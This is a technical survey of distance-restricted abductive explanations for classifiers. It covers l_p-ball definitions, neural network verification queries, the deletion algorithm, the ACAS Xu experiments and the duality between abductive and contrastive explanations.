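# Distance-restricted abductive explanations: what is certified when free features may move only within a ball

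## What does an abductive explanation say, and what does a distance restriction change?

An abductive explanation of a classifier's decision is a set of input features that, if kept at their original values, guarantee the same decision whatever values the other features take. No feature can be removed from the set without losing this guarantee. A distance-restricted explanation gives the same kind of guarantee, but only for inputs within a chosen distance of the original.

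Both notions belong to formal explainability, the branch of explainable AI in which an explanation is a mathematical claim about the model and a program proves the claim. Among better-known methods, LIME and SHAP give each feature an importance score, and Anchors picks out a set of features. All three treat the model as a black box, and none proves anything about every possible input. *Logic-Based Explainability* (Marques-Silva, 2024) dates the formal branch to 2018 and 2019.

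### Sufficient sets, abductive explanations, smallest explanations

A classifier is a function $\kappa$ that assigns each possible input to one of a finite number of classes. An input consists of $m$ features, and feature $i$ takes values from a domain $\mathbb{D}_i$, such as a set of two values for a yes/no question or an interval of real numbers for the brightness of a pixel. The feature space $\mathbb{F}$ is the set of all combinations of feature values. An instance is a pair $(v, c)$, where $v = (v_1, \dots, v_m)$ is an input and $c = \kappa(v)$ is its class. Each explanation discussed here concerns one instance.

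*A Symbolic Approach to Explaining Bayesian Network Classifiers* (Shih, Choi and Darwiche, 2018) describes a classifier small enough to check by hand. It decides on university admission from four yes/no features (work experience, first-time application, a pass in the entrance exam, good grades) and admits anyone whose computed probability reaches 0.5. An applicant with a "yes" on all four gets 0.9971. If work experience and good grades are fixed at "yes" and the other two features vary, there are four possible applicants. The lowest probability among them is 0.9057, so all four are admitted. Neither fixed feature is enough alone, since an applicant with only good grades gets 0.0426 and one with only work experience gets 0.0354.

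In general, a set $X$ of features is a *sufficient set* for the instance $(v, c)$ if

$$\forall x \in \mathbb{F}:\quad \Big(\bigwedge_{i \in X} x_i = v_i\Big) \;\rightarrow\; \kappa(x) = c.$$

The formula means that for every point $x$ of the feature space, if $x$ agrees with $v$ on every feature in $X$, then the classifier assigns $x$ to class $c$. The features in $X$ are fixed, and the rest are free. Much of the literature calls a sufficient set a "weak abductive explanation". This is the unrestricted version because the free features can take any values in their domains.

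The set of all features is always sufficient, because only $v$ itself agrees with $v$ on every feature. An *abductive explanation* is a subset-minimal sufficient set, meaning that it stops being sufficient if any one of its features is freed. Testing the features one at a time is enough, because freeing more of them only adds inputs on which the class might change.

Subset-minimal does not mean smallest. The applicant above has three abductive explanations, as one can verify from the sixteen probabilities that Shih and colleagues list:

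- work experience and grades (lowest probability 0.9057);
- first-time application, exam and grades (0.6105);
- work experience, first-time application and exam (0.5642).

None of the three contains another, so all are subset-minimal, but only the first is a *smallest explanation*, a sufficient set with the fewest features. Smallest explanations take far more computation to find. In *Abduction-Based Explanations for Machine Learning Models*, Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva (2018) obtain an abductive explanation with one query per feature to a reasoning program, whereas a smallest explanation can take exponentially many queries. Finding a smallest explanation is hard for $\Sigma_2^P$, a complexity class one level above NP.

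A *contrastive explanation* is a minimal set of features that can alter the prediction when only they change. The applicant keeps the place if any single feature changes, but loses it if work experience and any one of the other three features are both lost, so each of those pairs is a contrastive explanation. An abductive explanation must contain at least one feature from every contrastive explanation, because otherwise all the features needed to flip the decision would be free to change at once.

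### Distance, adversarial examples and verifiers

To restrict the free features by distance one needs a way of measuring it. Four norms are common:

- $\ell_0$ counts the features that differ;
- $\ell_1$ adds up the absolute differences;
- $\ell_2$ is ordinary straight-line distance;
- $\ell_\infty$ takes the largest single difference.

For example, the distance between $(1, 1, 1)$ and $(2, 1, 0.5)$ is 2 under $\ell_0$, 1.5 under $\ell_1$, about 1.12 under $\ell_2$ and 1 under $\ell_\infty$. The choice of distance affects how free features interact. Under $\ell_1$ and $\ell_2$, a large move in one feature leaves less room for the others, while under $\ell_\infty$ each feature can move up to the full radius regardless of the others.

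Machine learning safety first used distance to define adversarial examples, which are inputs that differ slightly from a correctly classified input but are assigned a different class. Given a radius $\epsilon > 0$, an adversarial example for $(v, c)$ is a point $x$ with $\lVert x - v \rVert_p \le \epsilon$ and $\kappa(x) \neq c$. If none exists, the classifier is robust at $v$ for that radius.

Testing inputs one by one cannot establish robustness when the features are real numbers, because the ball around $v$ contains infinitely many points. A *verifier* is a program that takes a network, a region of inputs and a property, and tries to either prove that the property holds throughout the region or find a counterexample. It is *sound* if it reports "holds" only when the property holds, and *complete* if it reports "holds" whenever the property holds. De Palma, Dolcetti and Urban (2025), in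 *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks*, model a verifier as a function with three outputs: 1 for a proof, −1 for a counterexample and 0 for no conclusion. A complete verifier in their sense never returns 0. Verification is NP-hard in general, so no known algorithm avoids exponential running time in the worst case, although *Do Feature Interactions Break Explainability?* (2026) also records rapid gains in what verifiers can handle in practice.

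### Adding the radius to the definition

Huang and Marques-Silva (2023), in *From Robustness to Explainability and Back Again*, put the two ideas together. A set $X$ is a distance-restricted sufficient set for $(v, c)$, with norm $\ell_p$ and radius $\epsilon$, if

$$\forall x \in \mathbb{F}:\quad \Big(\bigwedge_{i \in X} x_i = v_i \;\wedge\; \lVert x - v \rVert_p \le \epsilon\Big) \;\rightarrow\; \kappa(x) = c.$$

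The classifier must assign class $c$ to every point $x$ that agrees with $v$ on every feature in $X$ *and* lies within $\epsilon$ of $v$. A distance-restricted explanation is again a subset-minimal set with this property. Contrastive explanations are restricted in the same way, so the change must stay within the $\epsilon$-ball around $v$.

The restricted formula only adds one condition to the left of the arrow, which makes its claim weaker. Every set of features that suffices without the restriction also suffices at every radius, but a set that suffices at one radius may not suffice without the restriction.

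By the same formula, $X$ is sufficient within $\epsilon$ exactly when no adversarial example within distance $\epsilon$ of $v$ agrees with $v$ on all of $X$. Izza, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Distance-Restricted Explanations*, therefore describe a distance-restricted abductive explanation as an irreducible reason for the model not to have an adversarial example. If the ball contains no adversarial examples, the empty set is sufficient and is the only abductive explanation. Wu, Wu and Barrett (2022), in *VERIX*, a paper on explaining image networks, take this as a sign that the radius is too small to yield a meaningful explanation. Without a distance restriction, the empty set could suffice only for a classifier that gives every input the same class.

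### A classifier with three features

Huang and Marques-Silva illustrate the difference with a classifier on three real-valued features:

$$\kappa(x_1, x_2, x_3) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } 0 < x_1 < 2 \text{ and } 4x_1 \ge x_2 + x_3, \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

The input to explain is $v = (1, 1, 1)$. Its class is 1 because it satisfies both conditions: $0 < 1 < 2$ and $4 \cdot 1 \ge 1 + 1$.

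In the unrestricted case, a free feature may take any real value. If feature 1 is free, it can be 0, and the point $(0, 1, 1)$ gets class 0 because it violates $0 < x_1$. If feature 2 is free, it can be 4, and the point $(1, 4, 1)$ also gets class 0 because $x_2 + x_3 = 5$ exceeds 4. The same is true of feature 3, with $(1, 1, 4)$ as the counterexample. Since each feature can change the class on its own, an explanation must fix all three, and the only abductive explanation is $\{1, 2, 3\}$, the entire input.

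Now restrict the distance, using $\ell_1$ and $\epsilon = 1$. The free features have to satisfy

$$|x_1 - 1| + |x_2 - 1| + |x_3 - 1| \le 1.$$

The point $(0, 1, 1)$ lies at distance exactly 1, so it is still in the ball and still gets class 0. Fixing no features is therefore not sufficient. If feature 1 is fixed at 1, the condition $0 < x_1 < 2$ holds and the distance restriction becomes $|x_2 - 1| + |x_3 - 1| \le 1$. The sum $x_2 + x_3$ can then rise from 2 to at most 3, which is less than 4. Every such point gets class 1, so $\{1\}$ is sufficient. Its only proper subset, the empty set, is not sufficient, so $\{1\}$ is an abductive explanation.

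It is also the only one. The point $(0, 1, 1)$ agrees with $v$ on features 2 and 3, so no set that omits feature 1 is sufficient. The eight possible sets of fixed features compare as follows.

| Fixed features | Unrestricted | Within $\ell_1$ distance 1 |
|---|---|---|
| none | fails at $(0,1,1)$ | fails at $(0,1,1)$ |
| {1} | fails at $(1,4,1)$ | sufficient |
| {2} | fails at $(0,1,1)$ | fails at $(0,1,1)$ |
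| {3} | fails at $(0,1,1)$ | fails at $(0,1,1)$ |
| {1, 2} | fails at $(1,1,4)$ | sufficient, feature 2 superfluous |
| {1, 3} | fails at $(1,4,1)$ | sufficient, feature 3 superfluous |
| {2, 3} | fails at $(0,1,1)$ | fails at $(0,1,1)$ |
| {1, 2, 3} | sufficient | sufficient, features 2 and 3 superfluous |

The shorter explanation is easier to read, but also easier to mistake for a general rule. "If $x_1 = 1$, the class is 1" is true for all inputs within distance 1 of $(1, 1, 1)$, but false for $(1, 4, 1)$.

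### The unrestricted explanation as a special case

Ordinary abductive explanations are a special case of distance-restricted ones. If the radius is large enough for the ball to cover the whole feature space, the distance condition is always true and the second formula is equivalent to the first. Huang and Marques-Silva give the example of the $\ell_0$ norm with $\epsilon = m$, where $m$ is the number of features. No input can differ from $v$ in more than $m$ features, so the ball contains every point of the feature space.

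The admission classifier illustrates both ends of that scale. With $\ell_0$ and radius 4, the ball contains all sixteen applicants, and the explanations are the three listed earlier. With radius 1, only one answer may change, and the applicant's probability can fall only to 0.5642, so the explanation is empty.

The distance restriction also has no effect under $\ell_\infty$ with $\epsilon = 1$ when every feature lies in the interval $[0, 1]$, as pixel values do after the usual rescaling. Two numbers in that interval never differ by more than 1, so $|x_i - v_i| \le 1$ holds for every feature. A radius of 100% in an image experiment is therefore the unrestricted case. The three-feature classifier has no such radius in $\ell_1$, $\ell_2$ or $\ell_\infty$, because each feature can take any real value and any ball excludes most of those values. Only $\ell_0$ with $\epsilon = 3$ recovers the unrestricted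 definition for that classifier.

### Two meanings of "optimal"

The term "optimal robust explanations" often appears in papers on restricted explanations. "Robust" means that the guarantee holds within the radius, but "optimal" has two meanings, and confusing them leads to false comparisons of explanation size.

*On Guaranteed Optimal Robust Explanations for NLP Models* (La Malfa, Zbrzezny and colleagues, 2021), which introduced the phrase for text classifiers, assigns a positive cost to every word and calls a sufficient set optimal if its total cost is the lowest possible. An optimal set is a smallest explanation when all costs are equal, but may not be when they differ. If work experience cost 5 in the admission example and every other feature cost 1, the pair of work experience and grades would cost 6, while the trio of first-time application, exam and grades would cost 3 and be preferred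 despite its extra feature. A minimum-cost set is always subset-minimal, however, because dropping a superfluous feature would lower the cost.

Wu and colleagues kept the phrase but changed the requirement. They present their definition as the equal-cost case, which seeks the smallest number of features, but their written condition requires only that freeing any feature in the set, along with those already free, could change the prediction. That is subset-minimality, which they acknowledge by calling their optimality local. They settle for it because methods that find the true minimum often fail to finish on large networks with high-dimensional inputs. De Palma and colleagues also use "optimal" in this weaker sense. All three of the applicant's explanations are optimal under VeriX's definition, but only the first is optimal under La Malfa and colleagues' definition with equal costs.

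### Where the idea came from

The unrestricted definition grew out of two lines of work in 2018. Shih and colleagues started from Boolean functions. They compiled a Bayesian network classifier into a decision diagram, a branching graph that reproduces its decisions exactly, and looked for prime implicants, which are minimal sets of feature values that guarantee the decision whatever values the other features take. Ignatiev and colleagues started from abduction, the inference from an observation to hypotheses that would entail it. Here the prediction is the observation, the feature values are the hypotheses, and a logical encoding of the classifier is the background theory. The approach works for any model that can be encoded as constraints for a solver, and they applied it to small neural networks. Marques-Silva treats the two perspectives as equivalent and prefers the abductive one because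 it extends more readily beyond yes/no functions.

The restriction first appeared in text classification. In 2021, La Malfa and colleagues worked with networks that represent each word as a vector of real numbers, and they let each word outside the explanation move only within a bounded region around its vector. Wu and colleagues extended that definition to images and continuous balls in 2022. In 2023, Huang and Marques-Silva stated it for any $\ell_p$ norm, under the name of distance-restricted explanations, and related it to the unrestricted version. Izza and colleagues credit them with introducing the concept, which is fair for the general theory, but the bounded guarantee was already in the 2021 paper. *Explaining, Fast and Slow* (2025) starts from the restricted version, defining a sufficient explanation directly on an $\ell_p$ ball.

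Two difficulties drove the change, one of which was scale. According to Huang and Marques-Silva, formal methods could explain neural networks with only a few tens of ReLU units (the standard artificial neuron, which outputs its input if positive and zero otherwise). Tools that search for adversarial examples had improved enormously, but formal explainability could not use them because its definitions involved sets of features and not distance. With $\epsilon$ in the definition, any such tool that can hold chosen features fixed can also compute explanations, by testing features one after another. Marques-Silva describes this as giving up global validity for a local definition that off-the-shelf tools can handle.

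The new methods handle larger networks, but the improvement has been uneven. Izza and colleagues report that these methods scale to networks with a few hundred neurons. De Palma and colleagues are more cautious about minimality. They report that earlier methods compute provably subset-minimal explanations for networks of 20 to 60 ReLUs, but for larger networks compute only sufficient sets that may contain superfluous features.

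The other difficulty was that unrestricted explanations can be useless even when a program finds them. An explanation that lists the whole input is correct but uninformative. La Malfa and colleagues expected this outcome for most texts, because word vectors lie in a continuous, high-dimensional space where hardly any decision stays the same under arbitrary changes. Wu and colleagues also object that a guarantee over every conceivable input is neither necessary nor realistic. Restricting the distance excludes remote inputs, but it helps only if the radius is small enough. For the film review "the gorgeously elaborate continuation of the lord of the rings", La Malfa and colleagues found that the smallest explanation contains every word at $\epsilon = 0.1$. A larger ball can only make the guarantee harder to meet, so the smallest explanation also contains every word at any larger radius and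 when there is no restriction.

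## What must the verifier prove in each case?

Both definitions make a claim about every input in a region, and a verifier tests such a claim by looking for an exception. To test whether a set $X$ is sufficient, one gives the verifier the description of a counterexample: a point that agrees with $v$ on $X$, lies in the permitted region and gets a class other than $c$. Without a distance restriction, the query is

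$$\exists x \in \mathbb{F}:\quad \bigwedge_{i \in X} x_i = v_i \;\wedge\; \kappa(x) \neq c,$$

and with the restriction it is

$$\exists x \in \mathbb{F}:\quad \bigwedge_{i \in X} x_i = v_i \;\wedge\; \lVert x - v \rVert_p \le \epsilon \;\wedge\; \kappa(x) \neq c.$$

If the verifier proves that no such point exists, $X$ is sufficient. If it finds one, $X$ is not sufficient.

*The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) describes the same convention in the field's annual contest. Each specification defines a counterexample, and a tool proves the property by showing that nothing satisfies it. Wu and colleagues instead write the query as an implication from a condition on the inputs to a condition on the output, but the verifier's task is the same.

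### The two queries side by side

For a neural network, the query consists of bounds on the inputs, constraints that describe the network, and a condition on the outputs. Suppose feature $i$ ranges over an interval $[l_i, u_i]$ and the distance is $\ell_\infty$. The network computes a score, or logit, $f_j(x)$ for each class $j$ and predicts the class with the highest score.

| Part of the query | Unrestricted | Within $\ell_\infty$ distance $\epsilon$ |
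|---|---|---|
| Fixed feature $i$ | $x_i = v_i$ | $x_i = v_i$ |
| Free feature $i$ | $l_i \le x_i \le u_i$ | $\max(l_i, v_i - \epsilon) \le x_i \le \min(u_i, v_i + \epsilon)$ |
| Each ReLU, with incoming values $h$ | $z = w \cdot h + b$, output $\max(0, z)$ | the same |
| Output condition | $f_j(x) \ge f_c(x)$ for some $j \neq c$ | the same |

Only the bounds on the free features differ. The output condition treats a tie as a counterexample, which is slightly stricter than the definition.

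With $K$ classes, the output condition consists of $K - 1$ inequalities with "or" between them. A counterexample needs only one rival class to catch up with $c$, whereas a proof has to exclude every rival. De Palma and colleagues describe how verifiers reduce this to a single number, the worst-case logit difference

$$\min_{j \neq c}\; \big(f_c(x) - f_j(x)\big).$$

If the verifier can show that this number stays above zero throughout the region, no rival ever catches up.

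A regression network outputs a number instead of a class, and almost any change to the input shifts it a little. Wu and colleagues therefore add a tolerance $\delta$. A counterexample must satisfy $f(x) > f(v) + \delta$ or $f(x) < f(v) - \delta$, so the explanation guarantees that the output stays within $\delta$ of its original value as long as the free features move by no more than $\epsilon$.

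### Why a smaller region is easier to search

Most of a ReLU network is linear, and solvers handle linear constraints efficiently, so the difficulty comes from the ReLUs. If a ReLU's input $z$ (its pre-activation) keeps the same sign throughout the region, the verifier can replace the ReLU with a linear function. If $z$ can take either sign, the ReLU is ambiguous and the verifier may have to treat the two cases separately.

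Suppose a ReLU has input $z = x_1 + x_2 - 1$, where both features lie in $[0, 1]$. If both are free over the whole interval, $z$ ranges from −1 to 1 and the ReLU is ambiguous. If the input is $(0.9, 0.9)$ and each feature may move by at most 0.1, both features lie between 0.8 and 1, so $z$ ranges from 0.6 to 1 and the ReLU outputs $z$. For a radius $\epsilon$, the lower end of the range is $0.8 - 2\epsilon$, so this ReLU stays linear at every radius up to 0.4. Fixing a feature also narrows the range, but not always enough to remove the ambiguity. With $x_1$ fixed at 0.9 and $x_2$ free over $[0, 1]$, $z$ still ranges from −0.1 to 0.9.

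De Palma and colleagues explain how complete verifiers use these ranges in a procedure called branch-and-bound. The verifier first computes a lower bound on the worst-case logit difference, using a simplified network that permits every behaviour of the real one and some others. A positive bound completes the proof. Otherwise the verifier picks an ambiguous ReLU, splits the problem into the cases $z \ge 0$ and $z < 0$, and computes a bound for each. It keeps splitting until it has a positive bound for every subproblem or finds a counterexample.

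A common simplification replaces each ambiguous ReLU with a triangle. If the ReLU's input $z$ ranges from $l < 0$ to $u > 0$, the output may be any number that is at least 0, at least $z$ and at most $u(z - l)/(u - l)$. For $z$ between −1 and 1, this permits an output of 0.5 at $z = 0$, where the real ReLU outputs 0.

Because of that slack, the verifier can fail to prove a true result. Suppose a small two-class network has the ReLUs $h_1 = \max(0, z)$ and $h_2 = \max(0, -z)$, with $z$ as above, and a logit difference of $0.3 + z - h_1 + h_2$. Since $h_1 - h_2$ always equals $z$, the difference is 0.3 everywhere and the class never changes. Over the whole square, however, the triangles allow $z = 0$, $h_1 = 0.5$ and $h_2 = 0$, which gives a bound of −0.2, too low to prove that the class is constant. The verifier must split on the sign of $z$ to get a bound of 0.3 in each half. Within 0.1 of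 $(0.9, 0.9)$, both ReLUs are linear, so the verifier gets 0.3 without splitting.

$k$ ambiguous ReLUs can have up to $2^k$ combinations of signs, so each ReLU that the restriction makes linear can halve the search. The restriction also narrows the range of ReLUs that remain ambiguous, which makes their triangles smaller. At radius 0.5 in the example, $z$ runs from −0.2 to 1, and the slack at $z = 0$ falls from 0.5 to about 0.17. SMT (satisfiability modulo theories) solvers, which combine logical case analysis with arithmetic, also benefit because they have fewer cases to analyse. If a feature can take any real value, the unrestricted query gives the verifier no finite interval to start from.

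Restricting the free features to a ball does not improve the worst case, and verification remains NP-hard. For features in $[0, 1]$, the unrestricted query is the restricted query with $\ell_\infty$ radius 1, so a method that was fast on every restricted query would also be fast on every unrestricted one.

A small radius does not remove the difficulty either. One VNN-COMP benchmark encodes 100 formulas from 3-SAT, a standard NP-complete problem, as ReLU networks with inputs between 0 and 1. This input range is the $\ell_\infty$ ball of radius 0.5 around the point whose coordinates are all 0.5. Larger weights in the first layer would fit the same problem into a ball of any smaller radius.

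### One distance budget or a separate ball for each feature

Giving each free feature its own interval is correct for $\ell_\infty$ but not for $\ell_1$ or $\ell_2$, where the radius limits the combined change in the free features. Letting each feature move by the full radius independently would include inputs outside the ball.

The three-feature classifier shows that this can change the answer. With feature 1 fixed at 1, the class remains 1 as long as $x_2 + x_3 \le 4$. Both free features start at 1.

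| Permitted region | Largest $x_2 + x_3$ at radius 1.5 | Is {1} sufficient at radius 1.5? | Largest radius at which {1} is sufficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| One $\ell_1$ budget | 3.5 | yes | 2 |
| One $\ell_2$ budget | about 4.12 | no | about 1.41 |
| A separate ball for each feature | 5 | no | 1 |

A proof for separate balls also holds for a shared budget of the same radius, since the shared ball lies inside the box that the separate balls form. A proof for the shared budget may not hold for separate balls. A verifier that accepts only boxes can therefore prove sufficiency in $\ell_1$ by checking the enclosing box, but its counterexamples may lie outside the $\ell_1$ ball. Here it could return $(1, 2.5, 2.5)$, which is at $\ell_1$ distance 3 from the input, twice the permitted radius. To describe the ball exactly, the verifier must accept linear constraints that link several inputs for $\ell_1$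 and a quadratic constraint for $\ell_2$.

Huang and Marques-Silva define the restriction with a single budget shared by all the free features, as do Wu and colleagues. La Malfa and colleagues, working on text, give each word its own region. Outside $\ell_\infty$, a radius of 0.1 imposes different restrictions in the two schemes.

### Finding an explanation by deletion

A single query tests a single set of fixed features. To find an abductive explanation, Huang and Marques-Silva use the deletion algorithm, which they adapt from a 1991 method for finding minimal sets of contradictory constraints:

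1. Start with every feature fixed, so that $S = \{1, \dots, m\}$.
2. Take the next feature $i$ and query the verifier with only the features in $S \setminus \{i\}$ fixed.
3. If no counterexample exists, remove $i$ from $S$ permanently. If one exists, keep $i$ in $S$.
4. Return $S$ once every feature has had its turn.

The algorithm makes exactly $m$ queries. On the three-feature classifier, taking the features in numerical order, it runs as follows.

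| Feature to free | Unrestricted | Within $\ell_1$ distance 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | query with {2, 3} fixed: $(0,1,1)$ is a counterexample, so keep 1 | query with {2, 3} fixed: $(0,1,1)$ is a counterexample, so keep 1 |
| 2 | query with {1, 3} fixed: $(1,4,1)$ is a counterexample, so keep 2 | query with {1, 3} fixed: no counterexample, so free 2 |
| 3 | query with {1, 2} fixed: $(1,1,4)$ is a counterexample, so keep 3 | query with {1} fixed: no counterexample, so free 3 |
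| Result | {1, 2, 3} | {1} |

The algorithm maintains the invariant that $S$ is sufficient after every step, so the final set is sufficient too. $S$ is sufficient at the start because every feature is fixed and $v$ is the only permitted point. It stays sufficient because the algorithm removes a feature only after the verifier has proved that the remaining set is sufficient.

Subset-minimality needs a further argument because the algorithm never retests a feature it has kept. Let $j$ be a feature in the final set $S$, and let $T$ be the set of fixed features just before the algorithm tested $j$. The verifier found a counterexample $x$ that agrees with $v$ on $T \setminus \{j\}$. The algorithm only removes features, so $S \setminus \{j\}$ is contained in $T \setminus \{j\}$, and $x$ also agrees with $v$ on $S \setminus \{j\}$. Therefore $S \setminus \{j\}$ is not sufficient. This holds for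 every $j$ in $S$, so no feature in $S$ is superfluous.

The argument works for any permitted region that stays the same throughout the run, so one algorithm serves both kinds of explanation. Wu and colleagues point out that, for each feature in the explanation, the run also yields a counterexample, a concrete input on which the prediction changes.

The traversal order can affect which explanation the algorithm finds. For the university applicant with four "yes" answers, freeing work experience first leads to an explanation made up of first-time application, exam and grades. Freeing first-time application and then exam leads to the smallest explanation, which consists of work experience and grades.

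With many features, the $m$ queries take a long time because each depends on the answer to the one before. Izza and colleagues describe thousands of consecutive queries as a major bottleneck. Huang and Marques-Silva also adapt QuickXplain, an algorithm that splits the features into halves and can free a whole group after a single query. It needs fewer queries than deletion when the explanation is much smaller than the input, but can need more when there are only a handful of features.

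### What the verifier has to support

For this procedure, Huang and Marques-Silva require a tool that can fix chosen features at their input values through constraints of the form $x_i = v_i$. The tool must also be "sound", which in their usage means that it reports only genuine adversarial examples, and "complete", which means that it reports one whenever one exists.

This report follows the usage in verification, which swaps Huang and Marques-Silva's meanings of "sound" and "complete". A verifier that reports an adversarial example whenever one exists is sound, because it never returns "holds" wrongly. A verifier that always reaches an answer and reports only genuine adversarial examples is complete, because it returns "holds" whenever the property holds. The swap is exact only for verifiers that always reach an answer. One that sometimes returns "unknown" can still be sound in the verification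 sense, even if it misses adversarial examples and so fails Huang and Marques-Silva's test of completeness.

If the verifier wrongly returns "holds", the algorithm frees a feature the explanation needs, and the guarantee is false. If the verifier wrongly reports a counterexample or runs out of time, the algorithm keeps a feature that may be superfluous, so the set is still sufficient but may not be minimal.

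False counterexamples are easy to catch, because anyone can run the network on the reported point and check the class. VNN-COMP settles disagreements between tools this way, and it awards 10 points for a correct answer and deducts 150 for an incorrect one. A false "holds" is harder to catch because there is no point to check. The 2025 contest included a benchmark in which every instance has a counterexample that ordinary attacks struggle to find, so any tool that returns "holds" on it probably has a bug. One entrant, SobolBox, samples the region and can return "holds" without a proof, so it is unsuitable for formal explanations.

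As another safeguard, the verifier can output a proof that a separate program can check. *Marabou 2.0* (2024), a paper on the verifier Marabou, reports such proofs for 113 of 180 benchmarks built on ACAS Xu, an aircraft collision-avoidance system.

### The ACAS Xu experiment

Huang and Marques-Silva tested the approach in 2023 on 45 ACAS Xu networks, which advise aircraft on how to turn. Each network has five inputs describing the aircraft's state, six hidden layers with 300 ReLUs in total, and five outputs, one for each advisory. These networks pick the advisory with the lowest score, so the inequality in the output condition must be reversed.

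The experiment used three random points per network, 135 in all, and computed one explanation for each point at $\epsilon = 0.05$ and another at $\epsilon = 0.1$. Each explanation took five queries, one per feature, with a limit of 4,800 seconds per query. Marabou ran the queries on a two-core machine with 8 GB of memory.

| | $\epsilon = 0.05$ | $\epsilon = 0.1$ |
|---|---|---|
| Median time per explanation | 27 seconds | 494 seconds |
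| Longest time | 17,220 seconds | 16,505 seconds |
| Points with at least one timeout | 6 of 135 | 29 of 135 |

Doubling the radius multiplied the median time by about 18. It also left far more explanations without a proof of minimality, because that proof needs an answer to every query.

Explanations sometimes took longer to compute at a smaller radius. On one network, an explanation took 46 seconds at $\epsilon = 0.1$ and 1,111 seconds at $\epsilon = 0.05$. The larger ball contained counterexamples that forced the algorithm to keep four of the five features fixed, so the later queries had few free features. In the smaller ball, the algorithm freed four features, and the verifier had to prove that no combination of changes to them altered the advisory. Huang and Marques-Silva attribute such reversals to the number of freed features, because each one enlarges the space the verifier must search.

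The published figures contain a few errors. Four rows are marked as timeouts even though their total time is below 4,800 seconds. One point has an empty explanation at $\epsilon = 0.1$ but a two-feature explanation at $\epsilon = 0.05$, which is impossible because if the larger ball contains no adversarial examples, the smaller ball inside it can't either. These rows are too few to change the overall pattern.

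Huang and Marques-Silva compare their networks of 300 ReLUs with an earlier limit of about 20 for unrestricted explanations. The distance restriction may not account for all of this gain. According to Wu and colleagues, the earlier networks had a single hidden layer of 15 or 20 neurons and distinguished two handwritten digits, so their inputs were images with far more features than the five in ACAS Xu. The solver had also changed. Huang and Marques-Silva did not run unrestricted queries on the ACAS Xu networks, which would have isolated the effect of the restriction.

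### What verifiers manage in 2025 and 2026

Verifiers have improved since that experiment. Seven tools completed VNN-COMP 2025, with α,β-CROWN first, NeuralSAT second and PyRAT third. The benchmarks still included the ACAS Xu networks, now with a limit of 116 seconds per query to keep that benchmark within six hours. Other benchmarks used image classifiers with millions of parameters, and the largest network, VGGNet-16, had 138 million. The tools may not be able to verify every network in the contest, and the difficulty of a query depends on the region as well as the network. The VGGNet-16 queries, for example, range from changes to a single pixel to changes to all 150,528 input values.

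An explanation also requires many more queries than a robustness check. The contest's CIFAR-100 image classifiers take 3,072 input values, and each query has a time limit of 100 seconds. If the deletion algorithm treated each value as a feature and every query ran to the limit, one explanation would take about 85 hours.

Recent work therefore tries to speed up the whole series of queries. Consecutive queries in the deletion algorithm usually differ by one free feature, so FaVeX, an algorithm that De Palma and colleagues published in December 2025, can start a new query from the subproblems left by the previous one. It also tests features in groups first, then one at a time once the group tests stop succeeding. Together with a faster search for counterexamples, these changes made FaVeX up to 13 times faster on networks with 20 ReLUs and up to 16 times faster on networks with 100 than simpler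 methods that used the same verifier.

The same study computed restricted explanations for much larger image classifiers, with 24,600 and 230,000 ReLUs. Average times ranged from about 45 minutes to seven hours per image under the standard definition. The explanations are sufficient within the radius, but none of their features has been proven necessary, because the verifier found no counterexamples in those runs.

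In *FAME*, Boumazouza, Elsaleh and colleagues (2026) replace the one-by-one traversal. Their method computes bounds on the network's outputs over specially designed regions, discards features the bounds show to be irrelevant, and repeats this as the regions shrink. They report smaller explanations and shorter running times than VeriX+, a successor to Wu and colleagues' system, on medium-sized and large networks. The resulting explanation is minimal only with respect to the bounds, so it may still contain unnecessary features. They also estimate how far it can be from a truly minimal explanation.

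## How do the size and number of explanations depend on the radius?

A larger radius adds inputs to the ball, and any of them may break a guarantee that held before. The size of the smallest explanation therefore never decreases as the radius grows. But the deletion algorithm, which returns subset-minimal explanations, may return two features at one radius and only one at a larger radius. The number of explanations can also go up and down as the radius grows.

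### Contrastive explanations within a radius

A set $Y$ of features can change the prediction within $\epsilon$ if some input in the ball differs from $v$ only on $Y$ and gets another class. Such a set is a weak contrastive explanation, and a minimal one is a contrastive explanation.

Let $\overline{Y}$ be the set of features outside $Y$. Changing only the features in $Y$ can change the prediction exactly when $\overline{Y}$ is not sufficient, because a counterexample to the sufficiency of $\overline{Y}$ is an input that differs from $v$ only on $Y$ and gets another class.

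Every adversarial example yields a contrastive explanation. If $x$ is an adversarial example and $D$ is the set of features on which it differs from $v$, then changing the features in $D$ can change the prediction, and removing unnecessary features from $D$ leaves a contrastive explanation. In the three-feature classifier, the adversarial example $(0, 1.5, 1)$ changes features 1 and 2, but changing feature 1 alone is enough, so feature 2 can be removed.

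In the other direction, every contrastive explanation $Y$ comes from an adversarial example that changes all the features in $Y$ and no others. If the example left one of them unchanged, a smaller set of features could change the prediction.

Izza and colleagues state a stronger converse, which is false. They claim that if the features in which a point $x$ in the ball differs from $v$ can change the prediction, then some adversarial example is at least as close to $v$ as $x$ is. Their argument shows only that an adversarial example exists within $\epsilon$. For the three-feature classifier with $\ell_1$ and $\epsilon = 1$, the point $x = (0.9, 1, 1)$ is a counterexample. It differs from $v$ only in feature 1, and changing that feature can change the class, as at $(0, 1, 1)$. But $x$ is at distance 0.1 from $v$, and every input that close has class 1.

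### Hitting sets

A *hitting set* of a collection of sets is a set that contains at least one element from each set in the collection. It is minimal if removing any element means it is no longer a hitting set.

The university applicant with four "yes" answers has three abductive explanations: work experience and grades; first-time application, exam and grades; and work experience, first-time application and exam. A hitting set needs a feature from each. No single feature appears in all three, but five pairs cover them:

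- work experience with first-time application, exam or grades;
- grades with first-time application or exam.

These five pairs are the applicant's contrastive explanations. They are the minimal hitting sets of the three abductive explanations, which are in turn the minimal hitting sets of the five pairs.

Huang and Marques-Silva prove that this duality holds at every radius. At a given $\epsilon$, the abductive explanations are the minimal hitting sets of the contrastive explanations, and the contrastive explanations are the minimal hitting sets of the abductive ones. The proof is short:

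1. A set $X$ is sufficient exactly when $\overline{X}$ cannot change the prediction.
2. A set that can change the prediction can still do so after more features join it. So $\overline{X}$ can change the prediction exactly when it contains a contrastive explanation.
3. $\overline{X}$ contains no contrastive explanation exactly when $X$ has a feature in common with each of them.

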